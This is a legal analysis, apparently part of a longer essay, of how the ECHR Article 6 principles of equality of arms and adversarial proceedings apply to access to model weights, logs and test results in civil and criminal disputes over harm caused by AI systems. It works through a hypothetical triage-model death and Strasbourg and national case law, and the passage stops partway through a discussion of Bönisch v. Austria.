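# Equality of arms and access to the evidence in disputes over AI incidents

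## Who holds the evidence after an AI incident, and what Article 6 guarantees

Equality of arms is the rule that each party to a court case must have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. It is part of the right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets and applies. The rule is hard to uphold in disputes over harm from an AI system, because the company that built the system usually holds most of the records that could show what went wrong.

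In a hypothetical case, a man comes to a hospital's emergency department with chest pain. A nurse types his symptoms into an AI triage system, which sorts patients by how soon a doctor should see them, and the system ranks him as low urgency. He dies in the waiting room three hours later. By the time his family sues the hospital and the company behind the system, the company has replaced the version of the model that ranked him.

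The family are the claimants in a civil case and say an AI system harmed them. They know the outcome and may also have the medical file, which perhaps gives the ranking and the time but not the reason for the ranking. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that used the system when the harm happened. It can find out what the nurse typed, what appeared on the screen and whether anyone thought of overriding it. It may also hold some of the logs, which are records made while the system ran, such as inputs, outputs, settings, model version and safety flags.

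The developer, the company that built the model, holds the rest of the evidence. It has the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It also has the evaluation data, meaning the tests it ran on the model, their results and the internal reports on them. If the system runs on the developer's servers, most of the logs are there too. The developer also knows why it replaced the old version. The family cannot tell whether that was a routine update or whether engineers had noticed that the model underrated chest pain. Running the current version on the dead man's symptoms would not settle the matter, because it is a different model.

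Handing over files would close only part of this gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between developers or deployers and the party seeking evidence. Among them are the model, the documentation and the logs, as well as expertise, computing power and infrastructure, which get less discussion. People need expertise even to request evidence, since a family that has never heard of a safety flag will not ask for one. Model weights are of little use to people with no machine to run them on and nobody to interpret the results. Companies also do not keep logs indefinitely, and litigants have already fought over whether logs still exist.

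Custers (2024), in *A fair trial in complex technology cases*, adds two obstacles. Companies may treat their software, their data and what they have learned from the data as trade secrets. A full account of a model would also involve the data of other people used to train it (other patients, in the triage case), and a single user has no right to that data. Custers also points out that the judge may be no better placed than the claimant. A court that does not understand the technology depends on explanations from the defendant, who built or used it.

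### The civil and criminal limbs

Article 6(1) entitles everyone to "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time" before an independent and impartial tribunal. It applies to disputes over civil rights and obligations (the civil limb) and to criminal charges (the criminal limb). The family's claim for damages comes under the civil limb. If a prosecutor charged the nurse or a hospital manager with causing the death by negligence, that trial would come under the criminal limb. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), which covers criminal cases, the Court decides whether a charge is criminal by looking at how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and how severe a penalty the person risks. A fine that a state calls "regulatory" can therefore still count as criminal.

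Article 6(3)(d) applies only to criminal proceedings. It gives a person charged with an offence the right to question the witnesses against them, and to have their own witnesses attend and answer questions under the same conditions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Absent witnesses and other restrictions on the right to examine witnesses* (2025) records that "witness" includes expert witnesses and, in some instances, documents. So if an expert testified for the prosecution that the triage system had worked properly and the nurse had misused it, the nurse would normally have a right to question that expert. The dead man's family, suing over the same ranking, have no equivalent clause and must rely on the word "fair" in Article 6(1) and the Court's interpretation of it.

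The European Court of Human Rights has derived both equality of arms and the adversarial principle from Article 6. The adversarial principle is the right to know and comment on all evidence put before the court to influence its decision. The two overlap considerably, but the *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), in its volume on civil cases, describes a situation that separates them. If a court receives a written opinion from an outsider and shows it to neither party, it respects equality of arms as such, because both parties are equally uninformed, but it breaches the adversarial principle, because neither could respond to something that may have influenced the judge.

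The adversarial principle helps the triage family only with material that reaches the court. The civil guide cites *Yvon v. France* (2003) for the point that a party need not send its opponent documents that it has not given to the court. If the developer files an internal test report in its defence, the family must see it and have time to respond, but the principle alone does not require the developer to disclose a report it has not filed.

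Equality of arms is the more promising route, since it concerns the conditions in which each side has to argue. The Court found a breach in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), where the state had refused legal aid to people facing a far wealthier opponent. It found another in *Yvon*, where one party had a dominant position in the proceedings and much better access to relevant information. The Court counted that information advantage towards unfairness, but in the same judgment it declined to impose a general duty to hand over unfiled documents. Much of the disagreement about AI evidence is about how far a claimant can rely on the first point despite the second.

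### *Dombo Beheer*: two people at a meeting, one allowed to testify

The leading decision on equality of arms between private parties, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), arose from a banking dispute. Dombo, a Dutch company, said that its bank had agreed orally in December 1980 to raise its credit limit by 1.6 million guilders to 2.1 million, and had then frozen its accounts. The bank denied making any such agreement. Two people had attended the meeting at which Dombo said the agreement was made: Dombo's managing director, Mr van Reijendam, and the manager of the bank's Nijmegen branch, Mr van W.

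Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case, and it treated a company's director as the company. Dombo dismissed its director before the hearing, but the judge thought the dismissal was a sham to let the director testify and refused to hear him. The same judge heard van W., the bank's branch manager, because he was not a director of the bank. His statement filled four pages of the official record. The Dutch appeal court gave a written statement from Dombo's director no more weight than the company's own assertions, found the testimony of another Dombo witness inconsistent, and held that Dombo had not proved the agreement. The Dutch Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with this, reasoning that a judge can always allow for a witness's ties to one side when deciding how far to believe him.

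The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, by five votes to four. The majority held that in litigation between private interests, each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not put it at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. Dombo had to prove an oral agreement, but the Dutch court had heard only one of the two men who negotiated, although they had done so on an equal footing. The majority found that this violated Article 6(1). It expressly declined to decide whether a legal system may in general bar parties from testifying, and it repeated that states have "greater latitude" in civil cases than in criminal ones.

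A difference in treatment does not always violate Article 6. The civil guide of the European Court of Human Rights compares *Dombo* with *Ankerl v. Switzerland* (1996), where one side's witness gave evidence under oath and the other side's did not. The Court found no violation because the difference had not in practice influenced the outcome. A claimant in an AI case would therefore do well to show both that the other side had the missing evidence and what that evidence could have proved.

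The dissents in *Dombo* concerned the meaning of the test. One called the majority's phrasing not "particularly fortunate", because readers might take it to give equality of arms substantive implications. Another, the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Bernhardt and Pekkanen* (1993), described what the principle requires in civil cases as "equality of chances and possibilities". The facts explain the worry, because the Dutch rule was even-handed on paper, and neither party could be a witness for itself. Its effect was unequal only because the bank had sent an employee who did not count as the bank and so could testify. The majority looked at that effect. The triage family need a court to do the same, because no rule of procedure stops them from filing whatever they like, but they have very little to file.

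*Dombo* is difficult to apply to the family's case, however. Dombo's own director was willing to testify and the court stopped him, whereas the evidence the family lacks belongs to the defendant. Under *Dombo*, a court may not exclude one side's evidence while admitting the other's, but it takes a further argument to establish a duty to make a company open its files. The parallel is closest where the developer relies on its own tests of the model and the court refuses to let the family run theirs.

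### How a treaty between states reaches a company

The Convention binds states, so a developer cannot violate Article 6 and the family cannot take the developer to Strasbourg. But the family sues the developer in a national court, and the state is responsible for how its courts run the trial. In *Dombo*, the Dutch government argued that the bank was mainly responsible for any loss to the company. That argument concerned compensation and did not affect the finding that the Dutch courts had run an unfair trial.

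The European Court of Human Rights awarded the company only 40,000 guilders towards its costs in Strasbourg, less legal aid already paid. It refused to compensate the company for losing the national case, because that would have meant assuming that the director's testimony would have won it. If the triage family won in Strasbourg, they would similarly learn that their trial had been unfair, but not whether the model was defective. In practice, Article 6 is most useful earlier, when the family's lawyer cites it to a national judge who is deciding whether to order disclosure (the handing over of relevant evidence that a party holds).

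If the hospital is public, the family may have additional protection. In *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that a state denies a litigant a fair hearing if, without good cause, it blocks access to documents in its possession that would have helped the litigant's case. That rule might cover a public hospital's logs, but it would not cover a private developer's weights, at least not directly.

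Article 6 binds the courts of every state that has ratified the Convention, including all EU member states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. It does not bind courts in the United States, where many of the large developers are based, so American rulings on access to AI evidence can show how such disputes go in practice but not what Article 6 requires.

The European Court of Human Rights reviews whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. It does not rehear the facts, and it leaves the rules of evidence largely to national law. According to the Court's civil guide, the right to disclosure is not absolute, and a restriction can be made up for by other steps in the procedure, which lawyers call counterbalancing safeguards. A national judge who refused the family access to the weights would therefore not breach Article 6 by that refusal alone, because the Court would also consider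 what else the judge had done to make up for it.

### AI as evidence and AI as the alleged cause

Writing on AI and fair trials often conflates two situations that raise different problems. In one, someone submits an AI system's output to a court as evidence, such as a facial recognition match or a set of documents that software selected from a larger collection. In the other, the AI system itself allegedly caused the harm, as in the triage case.

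Most of the existing guidance deals with AI as evidence. The Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the Convention, warns of unfairness where a party cannot properly scrutinise AI-analysed data used against it. It considers that the adversarial principle probably requires that the party be able to challenge a system's scientific validity, biases and errors. It points to *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), in which defendants complained that they could not see all the data the prosecution had processed with e-discovery software. The Court accepted that denying access to at least one of the data sets raised an issue under Article 6. It found no violation, partly because the prosecution did not know what was in the full collection either, and partly because the defendants had never formally asked a court for access. The triage developer would struggle to rely on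 the first reason, since it built the model and ran the tests. Given the second, the family's lawyer would be wise to request access in writing and get a ruling on the request.

When the AI system is the alleged cause, the parties may agree on its output, in this case that it ranked the man as low urgency. They dispute why it did so, whether a sound system would have done the same, and what the developer knew beforehand. The material that bears on those questions may never enter the court file, and the adversarial principle does not apply to it until it does. Custers argues that where a technology leads to a decision affecting someone's legal position, giving them limited or no information about how it works would violate equality of arms. However, the case law he relies on there concerns documents that were already part of the litigation. His conclusion may be right, but it needs an argument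 about unfiled evidence that those cases do not supply.

The European Court of Human Rights has not supplied one in a case about AI either. Its *Article 6 Civil* page lists the rulings it selects for updating its civil guide. Going by the page's short descriptions, none of the fifty most recent, from July 2024 to October 2026, concerns harm done by an AI system. The nearest official statement is a 2016 Council of Europe recommendation, which urges member states to provide accessible legal aid and to guarantee equality of arms when alleged victims of human rights abuses by businesses bring civil claims against those businesses. It does not mention access to a defendant's technology. Anyone arguing about the triage case therefore has to reason from cases about bank managers, medical experts and secret files, and from criminal cases in which a machine's output was the evidence.

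People who do so arrive at four different views of what Article 6 implies:

- A party must be able to examine the model, through the weights or at least through query access (permission to send inputs to the model and record its outputs), because nobody can effectively challenge a system they have no means of testing.
- A shared examination by an independent expert is enough, provided that both sides can take a real part in it, a condition associated with *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997).
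- A shifted burden of proof can replace access, so that a court presumes the defect or its causal role and leaves the developer to disprove it, as the EU's Product Liability Directive provides in certain circumstances.
- National evidence law may leave the model closed, so long as the trial as a whole remains fair.

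## The view that a party must be able to examine the model

The view that a party must be able to examine the model extends the right to question witnesses to evidence produced by machines. Suppose a prosecutor charges the nurse in the triage case with causing the man's death by negligence. If a colleague testifies that the nurse typed the symptoms wrongly, the nurse's lawyer can ask where the colleague was standing and whether the two of them get on. If the prosecutor instead relies on a log entry, or on a test report in which the model handles chest pain well, the evidence may be just as damaging, but nobody can cross-examine it. Supporters hold that a party must have some way to test the evidence that decides the case against them, whatever produced it. For an AI system, that means access to the weights, or at least the ability to query the version that was running at the time.

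Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, set out perhaps the fullest version of this view in "Machine Testimony" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017). American courts are wary of second-hand statements because an absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, misremembered or misperceived, and lawyers usually expose these problems through cross-examination. Roth argued that machine outputs carry comparable dangers. A programmer can build in a falsehood, deliberately or otherwise. A bare score can mislead anyone who does not know what it measures, and faulty code can produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one. She proposed that opponents get access to the machine before trial so that they can try other inputs, and that they receive its earlier outputs much as they would receive a witness's earlier statements. In some cases courts would also order disclosure of the source code (the programmers'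 written instructions) or hear from the programmers.

Sabine Gless, a criminal law scholar at Basel, asked in 2020 how German and American courts could handle alerts from a car's drowsiness detector if a prosecutor used them to show that a driver was unfit to drive before a crash. The example resembles an AI incident because the system that produced the evidence was also running during the accident. Serena Quattrocolo, an Italian scholar of criminal procedure, argued in a book the same year that algorithmic evidence threatens equality of arms when the defence cannot find out how the algorithm reached its result.

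There is also a practical argument that a model is in some respects easier to examine than a person. Most of the usual reasons for leaving a human witness unexamined, such as death, a move abroad or fear of reprisals, do not apply to a model as long as somebody keeps a copy. An expert can also give the model the same case a thousand times with one symptom changed. The remaining obstacles are mainly the developer's interest in secrecy and the cost.

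### The test for witnesses whom the defence could not question

The view's main legal basis is a line of cases about absent human witnesses. The leading judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), dealt with two men whom English juries had convicted in unrelated trials. Al-Khawaja, a doctor, faced charges of indecently assaulting two patients. One of them killed herself before the trial, and the jury heard her statement to the police. Tahery faced charges over a stabbing. The only person who claimed to have seen him do it was too frightened to testify, so the prosecution read out that person's statement.

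Until 2011, the Court treated a trial as unfair if the conviction rested solely or decisively on a witness the accused had never been able to question. A smaller panel applied that rule in 2009 and found the trials of Al-Khawaja and Tahery unfair. The UK Supreme Court then openly declined to follow that decision. In 2011 the Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, gave up the automatic rule. The Council of Europe's *Court delivers judgment in the case Al-Khawaja and Tahery* (2011) presented this as agreement with the British courts that hearsay, a statement by someone who does not testify at the trial, does not automatically make the trial unfair.

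Under the test that replaced the rule, judges begin with the reason for the witness's absence. Death is a good reason. Fear may be one too, but the trial court must inquire into it and should treat reading out the witness's statement as a last resort. A defendant who frightened the witness away cannot complain about the absence.

The judges then weigh the evidence. "Sole" evidence is the only evidence against the accused. The Court reads "decisive" narrowly, to mean evidence so important that it is likely to determine the outcome. A statement with strong independent support is therefore less likely to count as decisive.

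If the statement was the sole or decisive evidence, the judges look for counterbalancing safeguards that allowed the trial court to assess its reliability fairly. The patient's statement was decisive against Al-Khawaja, but the Court found no violation because two friends testified that she had described the assault to them soon afterwards, and the other patient gave a strikingly similar account. Tahery's case had no comparable supporting evidence. The judge had warned the jury to treat the absent witness's statement with care, and Tahery could give his own version, but the Court held that neither made up for the lost chance to question the only person who claimed to have seen him commit the offence.

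The Grand Chamber revised the test in *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015). A German court had convicted Schatschaschwili of robbing two women in their flat. The women had returned to Latvia and refused to testify. A judge had questioned them before they left because they might not come back, but nobody appointed a lawyer to attend and question them on the suspect's behalf. The Grand Chamber found a violation by nine votes to eight. The European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note 191* (2015) records that the absent witnesses' testimony had carried "considerable weight" in the conviction.

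*Schatschaschwili* made the test more flexible. The lack of a good reason for a witness's absence still counts heavily, but no longer makes a trial unfair by itself. Courts must also look for safeguards where the evidence was neither sole nor decisive but carried significant weight. A group of dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights agreed with that extension and noted that most judgments since 2011 had already declined to find a breach automatically when there was no good reason for the absence. Judge Kjølbro, who wrote separately, thought applying the steps in their original order would easily have settled the case, and did not think the majority had departed from them.

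The European Court of Human Rights still uses the test regularly. In *Jaupi v. Albania*, a 2025 judgment about a murder conviction, the prosecution witnesses had good reasons for not attending and the untested evidence lacked significant weight. The Court's *Article 6 Criminal*, a running list of notable cases, includes two more from the autumn of 2026. *Lacote v. Belgium* concerned a man who could not have two prosecution witnesses examined at his retrial for murder. The most recent, *B.G. v. North Macedonia* (3 November 2026), concerned a man whose conviction for sexually abusing a minor rested on testimony the victim gave before the trial, without him or his lawyer present.

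In a case like *B.G.*, a court may have good reason to spare a child from testifying again, so much depends on what the authorities did at the earlier interview. The obvious safeguard is to let the defence lawyer ask questions at that interview, which the German authorities failed to do in *Schatschaschwili*. Early examination would matter at least as much with an AI system that the developer updates every few weeks. If the police or the court can foresee that the version involved in a death will soon be gone, *Schatschaschwili* suggests that they should let the defence test it before then.

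Suppose the nurse's conviction depends on a log, and the developer refuses to let the defence expert run the model. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for a witness's absence than death is. A judge who took the analogy seriously would ask, as with a frightened witness, whether the concern is real and whether protected access would address it. If the developer has deleted the old version, the expert cannot examine it, though that is not the nurse's fault. The log's weight would then depend on the other evidence. If a colleague also saw the screen, their testimony could make the log supporting rather than decisive evidence. Without such support, the nurse would be close to Tahery's position, and warning the jury that computers make mistakes would probably not be enough to make the trial fair.

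Even on this generous reading, the test does not fully support the claim that a party *must* be able to examine a machine whose evidence is decisive. That claim resembles the rule that the Court abandoned in 2011. Since then, the accused has had a right either to examine the evidence or to have measures that adequately compensate for not examining it. The question is then which measures could compensate for a closed model, and *Tahery* shows only that some are too weak.

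### Who or what counts as a witness

"Witness" has an autonomous meaning in Article 6(3)(d), which means that the Court decides who is a witness, whatever national law calls them. Otherwise a state could avoid the guarantee by relabelling people. In *Lucà v. Italy* (2001), the statement came from a co-accused, who was not a witness under Italian law. The Court held that this made no difference if the statement could serve to a material degree as the basis for a conviction.

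Experts fit this definition fairly easily, since they make statements to the court and can answer questions about them. In *Anna Maria Ciccone v. Italy* (2025), another case on the European Court of Human Rights' list, an appeal court overturned an acquittal without summoning the experts whose oral statements at the first trial were decisive for its ruling.

The right to examine witnesses is harder to apply to documents. In *Chap Ltd v. Armenia* (2017), a tax dispute serious enough to count as criminal, the Court applied Article 6(3)(d) to written information from an official and found a breach because the company could not question its source. The provision applied because the information came from a person the court could have summoned. A log entry has no such author. An engineer can explain how the logging software works, but did not see the nurse typing and cannot vouch for that entry.

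Roth would answer that this is why access to the machine must replace questioning a person. That is sensible, but it goes beyond *Chap* and *Lucà*, which extended the word "witness" to more people and to their written statements. The Court's most important judgment on machine records relied instead on the general right to a fair hearing in Article 6(1).

### Machine records that the defence could not check

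That judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), concerned a teacher from Kayseri whom a Turkish court convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The conviction depended decisively on a finding that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging application. The Turkish courts said ByLock was used only by members of the organisation that the authorities blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of it.

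In early 2016, Turkish intelligence officers gained access to the main ByLock server, in Lithuania. They shared lists of suspected users with other agencies but did not give prosecutors the raw data until December 2016. By then the police had arrested Yalçınkaya. During the proceedings he had access to all the ByLock reports that the domestic courts relied on, but never to the raw data.

The Court held that the trial was unfair without finding that the data was wrong. An appeal court had checked the data against internet traffic and phone records, which an expert confirmed, and the Grand Chamber said it had no sufficient basis to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock. It acknowledged an earlier incident in which traffic records had proved misleading because phones could connect to the server without their owners intending it. But Yalçınkaya could see his own traffic records and had raised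 only general concerns about them, so the Court accepted the domestic courts' assessment. Perhaps the judgment's most useful point for supporters of model access is that a defendant who cannot test a record need not first prove that it is false.

The Turkish government pointed out that Yalçınkaya had the reports that the courts used. The Grand Chamber replied that a defendant may still have an interest in the data officials used to generate them. The prosecution's duty to disclose extends to everything of potential relevance in the authorities' hands, including material that nobody has examined. The raw data might have helped him challenge the reports' completeness or their value as evidence. The data was relevant to whether he had used ByLock, and the claim that only members used it also rested on that data.

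That claim was open to question because people could download ByLock from public sites for about two years. The intelligence agency itself counted more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store and between 500,000 and a million from other sites, compared with 215,092 users on the servers. The agency considered the figures compatible, since people may download an application several times. But Yalçınkaya had no way to check this against the data, and the domestic courts did not explain how they had ruled out use by outsiders.

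The Grand Chamber accepted that there might have been legitimate reasons to withhold the raw data, which concerned thousands of other people. It said that a right to disclosure is not a right of access to an entire mass of electronic material. But it found that the Turkish courts had done too little to compensate for the applicant's lack of access. They never explained why he could not have the data or who had made that decision, so he had nothing to argue against. They did not answer his request for an independent examination. The one expert they used looked at reports already in the file, not at the raw data. The appeal court asked for the content of his messages but gave judgment before receiving it, and the material entered the file only after his conviction was final.

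Several safeguards would have helped with those failures. A judge could have reviewed the decision to withhold the data and given reasons that the defence could contest. Independent experts could have checked whether anyone had altered the data before December 2016, or the domestic court could at least have explained why that was unnecessary. Yalçınkaya could have seen everything the authorities had decrypted about him, including his messages and contacts. The Court did not say that a fair trial required all of these safeguards, and it repeated that Article 6 does not oblige a court to order an expert opinion merely because a party asks for one.

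The Court recognised that electronic data is easier to destroy, damage or manipulate than traditional evidence, and that judges may find it harder to authenticate. It declined to make the guarantees stricter or looser for that reason, but added that if the defence cannot test evidence at first hand, domestic courts have a greater duty to subject it to "the most searching scrutiny". A developer could cite this passage as proof that a closed model is acceptable if the judge scrutinises the evidence closely enough. The nurse's lawyer could reply that a judge who also lacks access, and has no expert to help, has little to scrutinise.

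The same problem affected many people besides the teacher. In *Europadomstolens domar*, a survey of recent judgments, Rogalska Hedlund (2026) reports a series of rulings from December 2025 about 2,420 people whom Turkish courts had convicted of terrorism solely for having a particular mobile application. The Court again called the process arbitrary and without a basis in law. An AI system that many hospitals use raises a similar problem, because the same untested assumption can decide many cases.

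Twenty years before *Yalçınkaya*, the Court decided a smaller dispute of the same kind in *Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece* (2003). Greek courts had convicted a bank employee of fraud, relying in part on extracts from the bank's computer records and on photocopies of cheques. The bank, a private company, said it was the victim of the fraud and so had an interest in the outcome. The employee repeatedly asked for the originals, but the trial courts never had them examined, so the defence could not compare the extracts with them. The Court found a violation of Article 6(1) taken together with Article 6(3)(d), because essential evidence had not been properly produced and discussed at the trial.

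German courts have had the same argument about speed cameras. They generally accept a reading from an approved and calibrated camera unless the driver can point to a concrete sign of error. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the authorities' refusal to give a driver material outside the case file, including the camera's raw measurement data, violated the driver's constitutional right to a fair procedure. If courts expect a driver to identify a specific error, the driver must be able to look for one. The request has to be specific and timely, and the material has to be relevant to the charge and potentially useful to the defence.

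The same court set a limit in June 2023, when it declined to take up a complaint about a camera that had not stored its raw data. The driver had not shown that a right to see existing information included a right to make the state choose cameras that save more. Saarland's constitutional court had taken the opposite position in 2019 and overturned a speeding fine because nobody could check the reading afterwards. Applied to AI systems, the federal court's position would give developers an incentive to record little, so that they have little to hand over. It would also make *Yalçınkaya* much less useful, because that judgment presupposes that the data exists.

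In all these European cases the defence wanted records connected with the event (messages, cheques, a measurement). None of the defendants won access to the internal workings of a machine. Supporters of such access usually cite *State v. Pickett* (2021), a decision by a New Jersey appeals court. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Its results linked Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code to contest the program's reliability before the judge decided whether to admit the results.

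The program's maker, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret. It argued that reading some 170,000 lines would achieve little and that published validation studies were a better guide to whether the program worked. The appeals court nevertheless ordered the prosecution to provide the code under a protective order, along with design and testing documents, bug reports and change records. It noted that independent reviewers had found errors in other DNA programs. Other American courts have refused access in comparable disputes, including a California court in *Chubbs* (2015), which involved the same program, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court in *Loomis* (2016), which involved a risk score used in sentencing.

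*Pickett* does not apply neatly to a modern AI model. People wrote TrueAllele's code line by line, and a reviewer can in principle find the line that is wrong. A trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody wrote and which cannot be read as instructions. A court that followed *Pickett* in the triage case might do more good by ordering disclosure of the testing documents and change records, the less famous part of that ruling, because they could show whether engineers knew that the model underrated chest pain.

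### A model that causes harm is not giving evidence

So far the machine's output has been evidence against somebody. In the triage case, the model's ranking of the dead man as low urgency was the event under dispute, much as a brake failure is in a lawsuit over a car crash, and was not produced as evidence for a court. A claimant who wants the brakes inspected does not invoke the right to question witnesses, and it is hard to see why a claimant who wants the model inspected should. Article 6(3)(d) concerns people who provide evidence for or against an accused, but the family are not accused of anything and the ranking was not evidence of that kind.

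This objection seems correct as far as it goes. It also exposes a difference in remedies. If the prosecution in *Pickett* had refused to produce the code, the judge could have excluded the DNA results, which would have left Pickett better off. Excluding the triage model's output would do nothing for the family, because the ranking is the centre of their own case. They need information, and a right to keep untested evidence out does not supply it. (Some models can generate an explanation of their own output on request, but whether such an explanation is reliable is another matter.)

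Supporters reply that the developer will put plenty of evidence before the court even if the model is not a witness. It may file a test report in which the model recognised nearly all heart attacks, or logs that suggest a typing error, or call an engineer to say that the system worked as designed. The family would lose if the judge believed any of this evidence. It is disputed whether the protections in *Al-Khawaja* apply to civil claimants, but these claimants do have the right to know and comment on the evidence before the court. legalblog.ie's *Crim Fair Procedures [ECHR]* explains, citing *Bajić v. North Macedonia* (2021), that in criminal cases the party decides whether a document calls for comment, and the Court does not generally require proof that withholding it caused any prejudice.

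The reply is good, and it narrows what the family can ask for. If the developer files a summary of its tests, *Yalçınkaya* supports a request for the results behind it, since a party that has the reports still has an interest in the underlying data. The family would want to know which version the developer tested, how many of the test patients had chest pain, and which cases it left out. A request for query access goes further but is defensible. If the developer says that the model recognises heart attacks, the fairest way to dispute this may be to run other heart attack cases through the same version. A request for the weights is harder to justify. A party would have to explain why neither the test results nor fresh queries could settle the point, and no Strasbourg judgment discussed here supports such a request.

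In the nurse's trial, the prosecutor may never have had the developer's files, which is a problem because the disclosure duty in *Yalçınkaya* covers material the authorities hold. *Papageorgiou* helps somewhat, because the records in that case came from the bank and the Court still held the state responsible for an unfair trial. *Pickett* puts the burden on the party that chose to rely on the software. That reasoning is easier to apply in the family's lawsuit, because the developer both relies on the tests and holds the data behind them.

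Article 6(3)(d) also covers defence witnesses, which gives the nurse another route. In *Murtazaliyeva v. Russia* (2018), the Grand Chamber asked whether the defence had given sufficient reasons for its request, whether the domestic courts had considered the evidence's relevance and explained their refusal, and whether the refusal had undermined the fairness of the whole trial. In *Iskrenović v. Serbia* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether domestic courts had breached Article 6 by refusing to summon a defence witness and to obtain video footage that the accused had proposed as evidence. The nurse could likewise ask the court to obtain the model's logs because they might show that the symptoms were typed correctly, without having to argue that the model had testified against anyone.

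None of this helps much against a developer that files no evidence. In a civil case where the family must prove the defect, the developer may be able to deny it, call no engineer, submit no tests and wait for the claim to fail. The cases on absent witnesses do not give the family a right to evidence that the developer does not use.

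## The view that a shared, independent expert examination is enough

In much of Europe, a judge can appoint an expert on a technical question without waiting for either party to file evidence. Supporters of a shared examination would use that power in AI cases. In the triage case, a neutral expert would run the version of the model that ranked the man who died, read the logs and test results, and report to the court. The family would not receive the model, but while the expert was still working, they would propose tests, question the engineers and comment on a draft of the report.

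A developer should find this easier to accept than handing its weights to an opponent, and the family would not have to pay for a full investigation of their own. The view also has firmer support in civil case law than a right to examine the model. The leading judgment is in a case that two parents brought against a hospital over their daughter's death.

### *Mantovanelli*: a report the parents saw too late

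In January 1981 Jocelyne Mantovanelli, who was 20, went into a clinic in Nancy for an operation on an infected thumb. More operations and skin grafts followed over the next year, and in February 1982 surgeons removed part of the thumb. In March she developed jaundice, fell into a coma and died. Doctors had anaesthetised her eleven times, each time with a combination of drugs that included halothane. Her parents believed that repeated doses of halothane had destroyed her liver, and sued the public hospital centre that had treated her.

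The Nancy Administrative Court could not decide the case from the file. In March 1985 it appointed an expert, Professor Guilmet, to report on whether the doctors had used halothane in line with accepted practice and whether the drug was linked to her complications. The court told him to comply with the adversarial principle, and French law required him to give the parties at least four days' notice of each step.

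Guilmet read the medical files and interviewed five members of the hospital's staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation. Nobody told the parents or their lawyer when the interviews would take place. They found out which documents he had used when they received his finished report that July. He concluded that the doctors had used halothane properly and that the patient must have died of an unforeseeable allergic-type reaction peculiar to her. He described this as a plausible hypothesis constructed after the event.

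The parents asked the court to set the report aside and order a new one. In November 1988 the court agreed that Guilmet had broken the notice rule. It relied on his findings anyway, because the parents had not disputed the facts in them, and dismissed the claim. An appeal court upheld that decision in 1992. It said that if the parents thought the report was inadequate, they should have specified what needed further inquiry.

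The parents won *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997) in the European Court of Human Rights by five votes to four. The majority first held that the adversarial principle applies to proceedings before a tribunal, and that an expert is not a tribunal. Parties therefore have no general right to attend a court expert's interviews or see the documents the expert uses, as long as they can participate properly before the court itself. The majority also held that the breach of the French notice rule did not by itself make the trial unfair.

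The trial was unfair because the court had asked Guilmet to decide the same question it had to answer itself, whether the way doctors gave halothane showed negligence. That question belonged to a technical field outside the judges' knowledge, so although they were free to reject his report, it was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on their view of the facts. Since the judges also refused to order a new report, the parents could have commented effectively only before Guilmet filed the first one. No practical difficulty prevented this, because his work consisted of interviews and reading. The parents had no chance to cross-examine the five people he interviewed, who all worked for the hospital and were likely to support its case.

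The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, had gone further. It argued that an expert's inquiry tends to replace the court's own taking of evidence and that challenging only the finished report is too late, so parties should always be able to challenge the evidence in front of the expert. The Court also ruled in the Mantovanellis' favour but did not adopt that rule, so a claimant who relies on the judgment has to show that the expert's report will in practice decide the case.

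Three of the dissenting judges pointed out that the parents had more than three years between receiving the report and the court hearing, and could have used that time to answer it, for instance with the help of their own medical expert. The fourth dissenter, the French judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, added that the parents had given no reasons for wanting a second report, and that judges constantly rule on technical reports without being specialists.

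The dissenters had a reasonable point about the Mantovanellis. According to the French government, the parents could have asked to see the medical file through a doctor of their choice, and that doctor might have read the same pages as Guilmet and disagreed with him. The triage family could do much less with three years, because their own expert could criticise the court expert's reasoning but could not repeat the tests without access to the model. The dissenters' remedy works only for a party with access to the underlying material, which the family lack.

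Pettiti also observed that a laboratory report calls for different methods from a report on a road accident. A developer could argue from this that tests on a confidential model are not like interviews, and that letting the family attend would create the kind of practical difficulty that was missing in Nancy. This is not very convincing, because watching somebody type symptoms into a system, in person or by video, is hardly more difficult than sitting in on an interview.

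### Whose expert it is

Taking part in an expert examination achieves little if the expert belongs to the other side. *Bönisch v. Austria*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1985, concerned the owner of a meat-smoking firm in Vienna. A federal food institute tested two samples of his meat and found 2.7 and 3.0 parts per billion of benzopyrene, which can cause cancer, when the permitted maximum was 1. The institute's director wrote the report that led to the prosecution, and the criminal court then appointed him as its neutral expert.

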